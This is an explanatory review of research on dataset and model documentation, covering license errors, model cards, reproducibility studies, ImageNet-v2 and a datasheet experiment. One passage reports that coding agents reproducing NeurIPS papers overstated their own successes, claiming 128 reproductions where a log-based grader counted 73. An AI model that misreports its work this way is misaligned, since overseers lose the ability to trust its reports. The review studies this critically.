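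*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) found that three platforms often gave wrong licenses, or none, for 1,858 text datasets that developers use to refine language models. Working with legal experts, the researchers compared the information on the platforms with the license that each dataset's creators had chosen.

| Result | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
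|---|---|---|---|
| Platform showed no license | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Platform and audit agreed on the permitted use | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Platform was more permissive than the audit | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Platform allowed commercial use, but the creators restricted it | 3% | 7% | 0.4% |

The percentages in the third row include datasets with a restriction that the platform left out. The last row, calculated from the audit's counts, covers only labels that could mislead a company into thinking it had permission. Still, a company had little reason to trust a Hugging Face label that allowed commercial use. Of the 462 datasets with such a label, the auditors agreed with the label on 176 (38%), found a restriction on 122, and found no license from the creators of the other 164. Contributors had often mistaken a project's code license for its data license.

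Five large collections supplied 92% of the datasets, so the percentages mostly describe those five. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' output to build competing products, and the auditors treated this as a ban on commercial use. They acknowledge that the terms may not bind people who did not generate the text themselves.

More recently, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets and models labeled with one of three popular licenses, which let people reuse work freely if they keep the license text and copyright notice. Only 2.3% of 1,015 datasets and 3.2% of 4,077 models on Hugging Face included both, compared with 74.2% of 16,408 applications on GitHub. Even when a model included both, applications that used it kept its copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases.

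Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who reuse work labeled with a license but missing the license text may fall outside the license's terms. They say they are not lawyers, and their results do not show that any particular use is illegal. Their software looked for nearly the full text of the license, so a page that only named or linked to it would fail the check. A company's lawyers could start from the label but would need to ask the creators for the missing text and the copyright holder's name.

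Many models still have no license label. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) found license labels for 46.8% of 191,375 model repositories on Hugging Face in May 2026. They searched mainly for small models and models adapted from others, so the share for the whole platform may differ.

### Whether a detailed card attracts users

People looking for a model have similar problems. Lu and colleagues also checked 2,214 research papers about such models and could match only 5.6% to a specific Hugging Face repository. Someone reading about a model may struggle to find the right files and might choose whichever version has the best description.

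Liang and colleagues tested whether better descriptions lead to more downloads. They chose 42 models created in 2021 or 2022 from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Each had either no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards averaging 597 words, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team published 26 of them in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they randomly selected 92 similar models and left their cards unchanged.

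They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. To stop the most popular models from dominating the result, they divided each model's downloads by its own average from before the change. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with new cards:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

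- Y is a model's downloads relative to its earlier average.
- T is 1 for models with new cards and 0 for the comparison models.
- P is 1 for the weeks after the change and 0 for the weeks before.
- β₀ is the comparison group's average before the change. It equals 1 because of the division.
- β₁ is the difference between the groups before the change, which is 0 for the same reason.
- β₂ is the change in the comparison group.
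- β₃ is the additional change in the group with new cards, and so the estimated effect of the cards.

| Cards published | Models | Change with new cards (95% interval) | Change in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of November 7 | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Week of November 14 | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change (p = 0.30) |

In the first batch, β₂ is 0.024 and β₂ + β₃ is 0.022, so β₃ is −0.002, which is practically zero. In the second batch, the difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.01).

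The split between the batches weakens the case that the cards caused the increase. The same person wrote both sets of cards for models that met the same criteria, so a real effect should have appeared in both, but the whole increase comes from the smaller batch. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. However, Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both publication dates. A holiday should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group, but those rose slightly. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and call for larger randomized studies.

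Even a consistent increase in downloads would not show that people used the models well. Someone may download a model, find it unsuitable and delete it, or a program may download the same model every night. A good card could also reduce downloads by steering people away from unsuitable models. For example, a children's hospital would look elsewhere if the triage model's card stated clearly that it was unreliable for children.

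### Downloads and the match with a template

Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, looked for a relationship between documentation and downloads without changing any model cards. As of December 22, 2025, Hugging Face had 2,305,649 models, of which 753,881 (33%) had no card. In October 2022, more than half of its models had no card.

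Many of the newer cards may be nearly empty. The two most common words in them are "information" and "needed", probably because Hugging Face's template puts "More Information Needed" in each unanswered field. About two-thirds of the models also had no task tag, so someone who filters by task would not find them.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted how many words each card shared with NIST's draft documentation template, then compared the cards' ranking by shared words with their ranking by downloads. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

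| Sample | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| 16 models from across the whole range of downloads | 0.31 |
| The most popular models | −0.04 |
| 92 models with between 1 and 100,000 downloads | 0.33 |

With only 16 models, the correlation of 0.31 could easily be due to chance (by a standard approximation, its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7). The correlation of 0.33 is less likely to be due to chance, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.5, but it falls to 0.15 when Bajcsy and Keyrouz use the actual counts instead of rankings. They found no relationship among the most popular models. They suggest that these models may all have adequate documentation, and that other qualities, such as performance, also affect which models people choose.

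Shared words are a crude measure of quality, because a long card will match more of the template than a short one even if the long card is less useful. The counts may also be faulty. According to the study, 28 words from the template, including "available", "number" and "which", appear in none of the 1.58 million cards. That is almost certainly wrong for such common words. As with dataset cards, even if the relationship is real, causation could run in either direction.

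Bajcsy and Keyrouz propose a more direct test, in which software would follow the instructions in a model's card, run the model and compare its output with the expected result. This would show whether the documentation is good enough to get the model working, but not whether the model suits a particular hospital.

### When data change

Suppose the data scientist has trained her model on a dataset, and six months later the creators correct the arrival times for one winter. Croissant provides two ways to notice this. The creators can raise the version number, and they can publish a checksum for each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the file changes, the code no longer matches.

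MLCommons recommends marking datasets that keep growing as "live" and leaving out checksums for files that are still changing. A file for last year's visits can have a checksum, but the file for the current year should not have one until the year is over. MLCommons also recommends keeping the same version number when creators only add new records. The version number alone therefore does not identify the data behind a model, and the data scientist should also note the dates of the visits she used. Most participants in the study by Heger and colleagues had chosen growing datasets, so this problem is probably common.

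Version 1.1 of Croissant also has a standard way to record provenance. Creators can link a dataset to the one they derived it from, describe how they processed it, and state who assigned each label. A correction to the original dataset could then lead to corrections in later ones, if their creators recorded the links.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Creators sometimes withdraw a dataset. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analyzed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two of the three, had taken them offline in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance. Researchers kept using the data, partly because copies and derived datasets were still available.

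If creators don't delete a withdrawn dataset's page but keep it online with a notice giving the withdrawal date, the reason and any replacement, people still choosing a dataset will know not to look for a copy. Croissant's required and recommended fields do not include one for withdrawal, so creators would have to put the notice in the description.

A checksum can identify an exact copy of a dataset under a new name, but not a version that somebody has cropped, cleaned or compressed. To find altered versions, a platform needs provenance links, which the creators of a derived dataset may have left out.

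Tracing models to their training datasets is harder. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 listed their training datasets in the metadata. If a dataset were withdrawn, a platform could not use this field to find most of the models trained on it and warn users. Some other models could be traced through the model they were derived from, which was named in 53.5% of the repositories Lu and colleagues examined.

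A notice also cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded, and those people may never visit the page again. If the data scientist's hospital learns that her source has been withdrawn, its managers still have to find out why, because the reason may determine whether they can wait to replace the data at the next retraining or must stop using the model at once.

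## Reproducing results and rebuilding datasets

A researcher who doubts the triage vendor's advertised score can try to obtain it again. How much work this takes depends on what the vendor has shared. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, sort studies into four levels:

| Level | What the authors share | What the researcher still has to do |
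|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | The written report | Collect patient visits and write the program |
| R2 Code | Report and code | Collect patient visits |
| R3 Data | Report and data | Write the program |
| R4 Experiment | Report, code and data | Run the program and compare the results |

R4 takes the least work but is not the most demanding test, because someone who runs the vendor's program on the vendor's data will repeat any mistake in either. A researcher who writes a new program from the report also tests whether the report describes the method correctly.

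### An attempt to reproduce 30 highly cited papers

Gundersen and colleagues chose the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of the years 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight that needed special hardware or data the team could not obtain. Of the remaining 22, seven had public code and data (R4), and 15 had only public data (R3). The team spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact its authors, because they believed the documentation should contain everything necessary.

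The team defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset or function, and many papers report several. An experiment counted as reproduced if it gave identical results, or different numbers that led to the same conclusion. A paper was a success if all the experiments the team completed agreed with the original, and a partial success if only some did. "No result" means the team completed none.

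| Result | Code and data shared | Only data shared |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 1 |
| Partial success | 1 | 4 |
| Failure | 1 | 5 |
| No result | 0 | 5 |
| Reproduced at least partly | 6 of 7 (86%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |

These totals do not match the paper's own list of individual results, which labels one paper a success and nine a partial success. That makes ten, not 11. The labels seem to be wrong. The list also gives the percentage of each paper's experiments that agreed or failed, and applying the team's rule to these percentages produces exactly the totals above. For example, the list calls a 2014 paper on satellite-style "hyperspectral" images a failure, although six of its 16 experiments agreed and none disagreed. If the labels were right, the rate for papers with code and data would be 71%, and the other rate would still be 33%. (The text also describes the 33% as five out of ten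 studies in one place, but it is five out of 15.)

Some of these results count as successes on limited evidence. The team completed every experiment for only three papers, none of which had shared code, and ran out of time on 12. One paper counts as a success because the team completed one of its ten experiments and the result agreed with the paper's.

The contrast between 86% and 33% depends on treating each paper as one result. If experiments are counted instead, the percentages in the list imply that 20 of the 90 experiments (22%) in papers with code and data agreed with the original, compared with 41 of the 255 (16%) in papers with only data. Among completed experiments, the rate was lower for papers with code, at 44% compared with 55%. Two papers dominate these counts, one with 24 failures and the other with 34 agreements, so the counts do not show that code is useless.

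The sample is also very small. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 49% to 97% for papers with both code and data, and from 15% to 58% for papers with only data. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Even if the gap is real, the code might not be the cause, because authors who publish code may also write clearer papers or work on methods that are easier to run. The papers are all highly cited and at least ten years old, so they may not represent ordinary research today.

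Two other studies that Gundersen and colleagues cite suggest a smaller gap. Arvan and colleagues had the code and data for eight papers on language processing but reproduced only 25% of them. Raff reproduced 63.5% of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code, and the rate rose to 84% after contact with the authors. The rates are not directly comparable, because Raff had more experience with the methods and counted a paper as reproduced if 75% of its claims held up. But the higher rate after contact suggests that authors knew things they had left out of their papers.

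### When researchers cannot tell which data to use

Gundersen and colleagues recorded 20 kinds of problems. Four of them concern how the original authors had documented their data:

| Problem | Papers affected | Affected papers not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The version found online differed from the one described | 5 | 5 |
| The authors used a subset without specifying which | 1 | 1 |
| The authors did not share the processed version | 4 | 3 |
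| The authors did not describe how they divided the data for training and testing | 4 | 4 |

An outsider who tries to reproduce the triage model's score may get a different result if the hospital has corrected its records since the vendor downloaded them, or if the vendor tested the model only on weekday visits or dropped every visit with no pulse reading. If the vendor does not say which visits it kept out of training, an outsider may test the model on visits it was trained on and get a score that is too high. The vendor could prevent some of these problems by fully answering a datasheet's questions about collection and preprocessing.

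The link with failure is suggestive. Half of the 22 papers were not reproduced, so a problem that affected five papers but had no effect on reproduction would appear only in that half about 2% of the time. With 20 kinds of problems, though, one or two would probably coincide with failure by chance. Missing code may also explain part of the pattern, because code that loads the data shows which records the authors used and makes gaps in the written description matter less.

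Gundersen and colleagues also concluded that the quality of code documentation hardly matters as long as authors share some code, but this is less convincing. The team reproduced all four papers they flagged for not specifying the random seed, the number that makes a program repeat the same "random" choices. Omitting the seed obviously does not make results easier to reproduce. The team could probably notice the omission only where there was code to inspect, and they reproduced most papers with code anyway. With 20 kinds of problems as predictors and only 22 papers, their statistical model cannot separate the effect of omitting the seed from the effect of sharing code.

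### Why the estimated rate rose from 28% to 64%

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the text of each paper for seven items, including a link to code, the use of public data, and a description of how the data was split. They compared the model's answers with their own for 160 randomly chosen papers and found it accurate for most items, though less so for data splits and software versions.

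The share of empirical papers with both code and public data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. To turn this into an estimate of reproducibility, Coakley and colleagues borrowed the two rates from the study of 22 papers:

estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with code and data) + 0.33 × (share with data only)

- For 2014: 0.86 × 11% + 0.33 × 57% = 28%
- For 2024: 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% = 64%

Coakley and colleagues inferred this estimate from the documentation of the 56,800 papers, without rerunning any of the studies, and call it highly uncertain. Their formula assumes that papers with code and data were equally reproducible in 2014 and 2024, and that the same was true of papers with only data. The estimate therefore rises whenever more authors share code, whether or not other researchers can get the same results. Putting the low ends of both confidence intervals into the formula gives 35%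 for 2024, and the high ends give 78%.

The estimate counts papers without public data as impossible to reproduce. Their share fell from 32% to 9%, which accounts for part of the increase. When only papers with public data are included, the same calculation gives 42% in 2014 and 70% in 2024.

The language model also checked only what the authors had written and did not open the links, so a broken link or an incomplete program counted as shared code. In an earlier study, cited by Coakley and colleagues, Collberg and Proebsting could run the shared code for fewer than half of the computer science papers they examined.

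The rise in sharing is large and probably real, and it began before the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast each of the seven items improved before and after the checklists (or, at one conference, a guideline for an optional statement). Improvement was faster afterwards in only 15 of 35 comparisons. This is only weak evidence that checklists do nothing, because some items had little room left to improve. By 2024, 91% of papers already used public data. Authors also had to answer checklist questions about code and data but did not have to share either. Descriptions of hardware did improve faster at all five conferences, most of all at NeurIPS.

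### How well AI agents reproduce papers

Checking thousands of papers by hand would take too long, but AI agents can now do much of the checking. If the code and data are available and known to work, the best agents almost always reproduce the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, whose 39 tasks are based on published papers. The agents received the code, the data and a short introductory file, but no instructions for setting up and running the program. The best agent completed all 39 tasks, and four others completed 38.

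*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes a benchmark as biased toward projects that are already reproducible, because its makers used only papers whose code they had confirmed would run. The paper notes that in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even when the original code and data are available.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized experiment with 20 papers, in which people working with an agent took less than half as long as people working alone. Time was the main obstacle for Gundersen and colleagues, so a team repeating their study today could probably complete many more experiments in 40 hours.

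In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, along with whatever the papers' authors had released. They chose the papers without first checking that the code worked. For each paper, they picked one result that supported the main claim and took few resources to test, such as an accuracy of 79.42% in classifying satellite images. The agent had to run the experiment itself and get within a set distance of the reported number.

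| What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 12% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, did much better with everything available than with only the data. The difference the trained model made to its results was small enough to be due to chance. The trained model made little difference to the other three agents' success rates, but all four agents did worst without code.

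These rates are not the limit of what AI can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, and each agent tried each paper only once. The agents may also have seen some of the released code during training, which would make the papers with code look easier than they are.

The sample of papers offers some evidence of the trend toward sharing. Before choosing the 100 papers, Salunkhe and colleagues used another AI system to check what authors had released. It could open both the code and the data for 77% of the 687 papers with a complete check. Researchers today are therefore more likely to lack the trained model than the code.

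People who use agents for this work still need to see the logs. Across all 400 attempts, the agents reported 128 successful reproductions, while a separate language model that graded the attempts from their logs counted 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes but the grader counted only ten, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and the grader counted 27. Human graders also scored the runs and mostly agreed with the language model.

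Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger exercise at ICML, another machine-learning conference, in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. Another measure showed that 23% had at least one claim that an agent had contradicted or that was in dispute, although reviewers later rejected some of the contradictions. An agent's failure to reproduce a result is therefore a reason to examine the paper more closely, but it doesn't prove the paper wrong.

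### What the agents are missing

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the information needed to reproduce results appears in papers. They used PaperBench, a benchmark for which experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements. Missing hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each learning step) made up 26.2% of the gaps. Reports of benchmark scores often omit settings too, but those settings describe how testers ran a finished model.

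Missing files can also prevent reproduction. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that turns a paper's claims into plans for reproducing them. Of 272 plans that could not go ahead, 33.1% lacked code or a trained model. Most plans for a group of prominent ICML papers did run, but only 19 of the 132 that ran produced the reported number.

The available documents sometimes contradict one another. For seven of the papers that Salunkhe and colleagues used, the model card or a configuration file gave a different setting from the paper. An agent that followed the card exactly could measure something other than what the paper reported. Developers could avoid this by checking the card against the published experiment's settings, or by explaining why the released version differs.

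Poor documentation does not explain all the failures, though. Even with the code, data and trained model, every agent failed on most papers. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. Agents also tended to stop early, and failed attempts used only 29% of the available computing time on average. In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method but got a different number. No person tried to reproduce the same papers on the same computers, so the cause of the difference could be the agent, random variation or an error in the paper.

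Liu and colleagues tested whether better documentation helps. They reorganized each of 15 papers into a package containing its claims, code, settings and evidence. One agent worked from the package, and another, using the same language model, worked from the ordinary paper and its code. The agents attempted ten tasks per paper. The average success rate, with harder tasks counting for more, was 64.4% with the package and 57.4% without it. The advantage was greatest on the hardest tasks, which depended most on settings missing from the papers.

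This is some of the most direct evidence that documentation affects reproduction, but it is weak. The agent did better with the package on eight papers, the same on five and worse on two. If the package made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about one time in nine. The researchers also used the experts' list of requirements to prepare the packages, and the judge graded the results using requirements from the same benchmark. The agent with the package therefore had information that an ordinary author might not think to include. Its advantage is better evidence of what an unusually complete record could achieve than of what a typical datasheet or model card would.

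A partial reproduction can also look more complete than it is. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested agents on social-science papers without giving them the original code. The agents reproduced individual estimates more accurately than whole tables or papers. Someone checking the triage vendor's claims should therefore ask for the error rates of every age group, because the overall rate could be the easiest result to reproduce.

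### Rebuilding ImageNet from its documentation

If the researcher instead wants to know whether the triage model's score holds up on new data, reproducing the original score is not enough. One option is to rebuild the dataset.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that had been a standard test for image-recognition models for almost ten years. They chose it partly because its creators had documented the process carefully. They followed the original steps closely:

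1. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original creators had used, for images from a similar period.
2. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select those that contained a particular object, with instructions based on the original ones.
3. They calculated each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it. At least ten workers saw each image.
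4. They chose ten images for each type of object so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.
5. They looked through the chosen images and removed any with the wrong label.

The resulting test set, ImageNet-v2, has 10,000 images. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original, and the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models barely changed, so the original test set was still a good guide to which model was better, even though it overstated their accuracy on the new images.

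Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder than the original test images. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had instead tuned their models to the original images over the years, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

They also built two other versions from the same pool of photographs. All three contained correctly labeled images and differed only in the rule for choosing them.

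| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Use the images selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing this one rule moved the average score by about 14 points, so a description such as "workers checked the labels" would leave out one of the most important facts about the dataset. But it was still unclear why the first version was so hard. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%, so the matched images should have been about as easy as the originals, or slightly easier.

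### Why the matched images were harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people would select an image. A confusing image can get a high selection frequency by luck, and this happens more often in a pool that contains many confusing images. The original ImageNet images had already passed a selection process, while the new pool came from a search and probably included more confusing ones.

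To see how this creates a bias, suppose that every worker selects a clear image, that each worker has a 50% chance of selecting a confusing one, and that two workers see each image. Both will select a confusing image a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), exactly one will half the time, and neither will a quarter of the time. The original dataset has 84 clear images and 16 confusing ones, and the new pool has 100 clear and 400 confusing.

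| Workers who selected the image | Original dataset | New pool | Matched dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 84 clear, 4 confusing | 100 clear, 100 confusing | 44 clear, 44 confusing |
| One | 8 confusing | 200 confusing | 8 confusing |
| Neither | 4 confusing | 100 confusing | 4 confusing |
| Total | 84 clear, 16 confusing | 100 clear, 400 confusing | 44 clear, 56 confusing |

The original dataset has 88 images that both workers selected, and 84 of them are clear. To match it, the researchers need 88 such images from the pool. Only half of those in the pool are clear, so a random choice contains about 44 clear and 44 confusing images. The researchers then add 12 confusing images from the other two rows.

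The two datasets now have the same measured selection frequency, 92%. But new workers would select 92% of the original images (84% + half of 16%) and only 72% of the matched ones (44% + half of 56%). A model that recognized 90% of clear images and 50% of confusing ones would score 83.6% on the original dataset and 67.6% on the matched one.

The estimates of selection frequency in this example are not biased for any individual image. The bias comes from choosing images on the basis of those estimates. It shrinks as more people judge each image, because a confusing image is less likely to look clear by luck. Engstrom and colleagues show this with a simple model in which selection frequencies vary smoothly:

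share of the new dataset that still resembles the pool = (α + β) / (n + α + β)

Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. If α and β are both 2, as in one of the paper's illustrations, about 29% of the new dataset resembles the unfiltered pool when there are ten workers per image, and about 9% when there are 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image from ImageNet-v2 and a sample from the original. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, a gap of 4.5 points. The earlier measurement had put the new images two points ahead. Both averages probably rose because Engstrom and colleagues raised the workers' pay and set stricter entry requirements.

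The bias also appeared in Recht and colleagues' own data, so these changes do not explain it. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. They also used some workers' answers to choose the images and other workers' answers to measure the images' selection frequency. The answers used for choosing overstated that frequency by two to three points.

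Finally, they estimated how models would have scored if the two datasets had matched. Reweighting the images by the new measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some of the same bias remained, because even 40 workers give an imperfect measurement. A standard statistical correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the noise reduced it to 3.6 (±1.5). By the last estimate, 8.1 of the 11.7 points came from the faulty match. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but by all three methods, the faulty match accounts for more than half of the drop.

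The correction also weakens one of Recht and colleagues' arguments. With the correction, each additional point on the original test corresponded to 1.01 points on the new one (±0.09), so newer models no longer had a clear extra advantage on the new images. The remaining 3.6-point gap could come from tuning to the original test, differences between workers, changes in how people judged the images, or other differences between the photographs.

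ImageNet's documentation let another team follow the same steps years later, but this did not ensure that the new images were as difficult as the originals. Finding out why required the workers' answers for each image, and Engstrom and colleagues could check the explanation on the earlier data because they had those answers. Anyone who documents a dataset labeled by people should therefore record how many people judged each example and keep their individual answers as well as the final labels.

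A hospital that rebuilds the triage vendor's test set could run into the same problem. Suppose it chooses visits where two nurses agreed on the urgency, to match the level of agreement in the vendor's data. Some of those nurses will have agreed by chance, so the chosen visits may be harder to rank than the vendor's. Before blaming the model for a lower score, the hospital should have other nurses judge a sample of visits from both datasets.

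## Whether documentation helps engineers notice problems

An engineer can read that only 4% of the patients in the triage data are children and not notice that this could be a problem. If she does notice, she still has to work out which children the model is likely to rank wrongly, and then act, perhaps by asking the vendor for a test.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, similarly distinguishes between recognizing an ethical issue, understanding the particular case, and judging what to do. Winecoff and Bogen group limited ethical awareness with barriers to ethical action in their list of obstacles, but the two need different remedies. A better document might help an engineer who has overlooked a problem, but not one who lacks the authority to fix it.

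### A face-recognition task with planted problems

Boyd recruited 23 people through a meetup group, online forums and referrals. All of them worked with machine learning or were studying it. They averaged three and a half years' experience, and eight were students. She randomly assigned 11 to receive a datasheet and 12 to work without one.

Everyone got the same brief. A national chain of jewelry stores wanted software to detect faces in its stores, and later to recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behavior. Participants also got 171 photographs of faces, supposedly a random sample of the training data. In fact, Boyd had selected them so that 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. The task contained four ethical problems that she knew about:

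- the privacy of the people in the photographs
- the privacy of people in the stores
- bias in face recognition
- the punishment of people for crimes they had not committed

The datasheet disclosed facts about two of these. It stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people shown may not have agreed to publication.

Participants spent about 25 minutes on their own computers deciding whether and how to use the data, thinking aloud as they worked. Boyd then asked about their plans, then what a model trained on these photographs would be useful for, and finally whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

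| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Of the engineers with a datasheet, 64% raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.22. If the datasheet made no difference, random assignment would still produce a split at least this unlikely more than one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the 30-point difference runs from about −9 to +59 points. A study would need roughly 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Boyd's result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it does not establish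 that datasheets help.

Some participants raised issues while reading the datasheet, which adds some evidence that it helped them. Ten of the 11 read at least part of it unprompted, and four of the seven raised their first issue while reading it. One of them was reading about how the data had been sampled and remembered that image software often has trouble with skin tones. Participants raised six issues in all while reading it, half of them in passages about technical matters. This fits the idea that plain facts about a dataset can prompt ethical concern. The one person who ignored the datasheet named no issue even when asked.

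The datasheet disclosed some of the problems, so the experiment partly tested whether people would comment on what they had just read. The groups were closer on biased training data, one of the disclosed problems, with five of 11 and four of 12 participants raising it unprompted. (The breakdown by issue adds up to 17 mentions of this problem, but the text gives 15.) Boyd also classified the remarks herself and could see from the screen recordings who had a datasheet.

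The experiment also measured only what people said, and they may have noticed more. All 12 engineers without a datasheet named an issue by the end, so they knew about such problems. Some may have thought ethics was irrelevant to the task until Boyd asked about it. A datasheet might work mainly by signaling that ethics is part of the job, which Boyd points out would still be useful at work.

The sessions took place in July 2020, when protests over the police killing of George Floyd kept race and policing in the news. This probably made both groups more alert to bias in face recognition. Engineers might be less likely to notice a problem that gets little publicity, such as a shortage of children in triage data. Boyd did not ask participants about their race or gender, but judged that three were women and none were Black.

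According to the dissertation's abstract, engineers with datasheets noticed issues earlier and more often. However, Boyd chose not to report the time to first recognition because she could not always tell when it happened. For instance, she counted a remark that face recognition was "scary", but not mentioning a troubling use without objecting to it.

When Boyd asked about ethics, seven of the eight people who had not yet named an issue did so. A manager who asks the same question during a project might get much of the benefit of a datasheet with less work. Boyd warns that people could get used to answering "no" and suggests asking at irregular intervals.

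### How the engineers used the datasheet

Participants who thought a problem through aloud spent between 33 seconds and just over nine minutes on it. Those in the datasheet group did most of this thinking with the datasheet on screen.

The engineer who spent the longest was at first reassured that a datasheet existed, because it suggested that somebody had already discussed the concerns. A less careful reader might have stopped there, but this engineer read on and concluded from the section on licenses that using the photographs was probably legal, though not necessarily ethical. They also realized that GitHub keeps earlier versions of files, so a photograph could remain available after someone had asked for its removal.

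Another engineer dismissed several answers as irrelevant to the task. After reaching the statement that nobody had analyzed how using the data might affect the people in it, the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

Three of the engineers without a datasheet also thought a problem through while working. One brought up Joy Buolamwini's work on biased face recognition before opening the photographs, but after looking at them called them "almost uniformly distributed", even though nearly nine in ten people in the sample appeared to be white. A datasheet that gave the size of each group could have corrected the mistake.

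Boyd says all three spent longer than average on this, but one took 3 minutes and 37 seconds, less than the overall average of 3 minutes and 52 seconds. She wonders whether datasheets make such thinking more efficient, but acknowledges that three people are too few to support the idea.

Some disagreements had little to do with facts about the data. Of two engineers who had datasheets, one thought that missing a thief would be worse than wrongly flagging a shopper, while the other worried that police might mistake an innocent shopper's wallet for a gun.

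### Few engineers reached a plan

Few participants decided what to do about a problem during the 25 minutes, so Boyd could not compare the two groups. The interview prompted seven more people to decide, five with a datasheet and two without. Many participants raised privacy concerns, but only two considered doing anything about them.

Most participants wanted to change the mix of people in the photographs, partly because the interviewers asked about additional data. They disagreed about the right mix. Some wanted it to match the stores' customers or the US population, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted it to match the criminal population. After noticing a problem with the mix, two participants considered a bad solution, darkening pictures of light-skinned people. One gave up the idea because facial features differ too, while the other started searching for software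 to do it.

All four engineers who considered replacing the dataset altogether had a datasheet. If datasheets made no difference, this would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But the interviews allow many such comparisons, and another points the other way. Four of the six engineers who wanted a person involved in the system's decisions had no datasheet.

The participants did not have to carry out a plan or defend it to an employer. One of them said it was important to be able to "raise your voice without losing your job", and a datasheet cannot guarantee that protection.

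### Analysts who could not tell what a model did

Boyd's participants at least understood the task. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) examined whether people without formal training could work out a model's purpose from its card. They recruited 20 analysts who used machine learning at work, half of whom rarely or never wrote code. Each analyst explored the standard card for a sentiment analysis model, which labels text as positive or negative.

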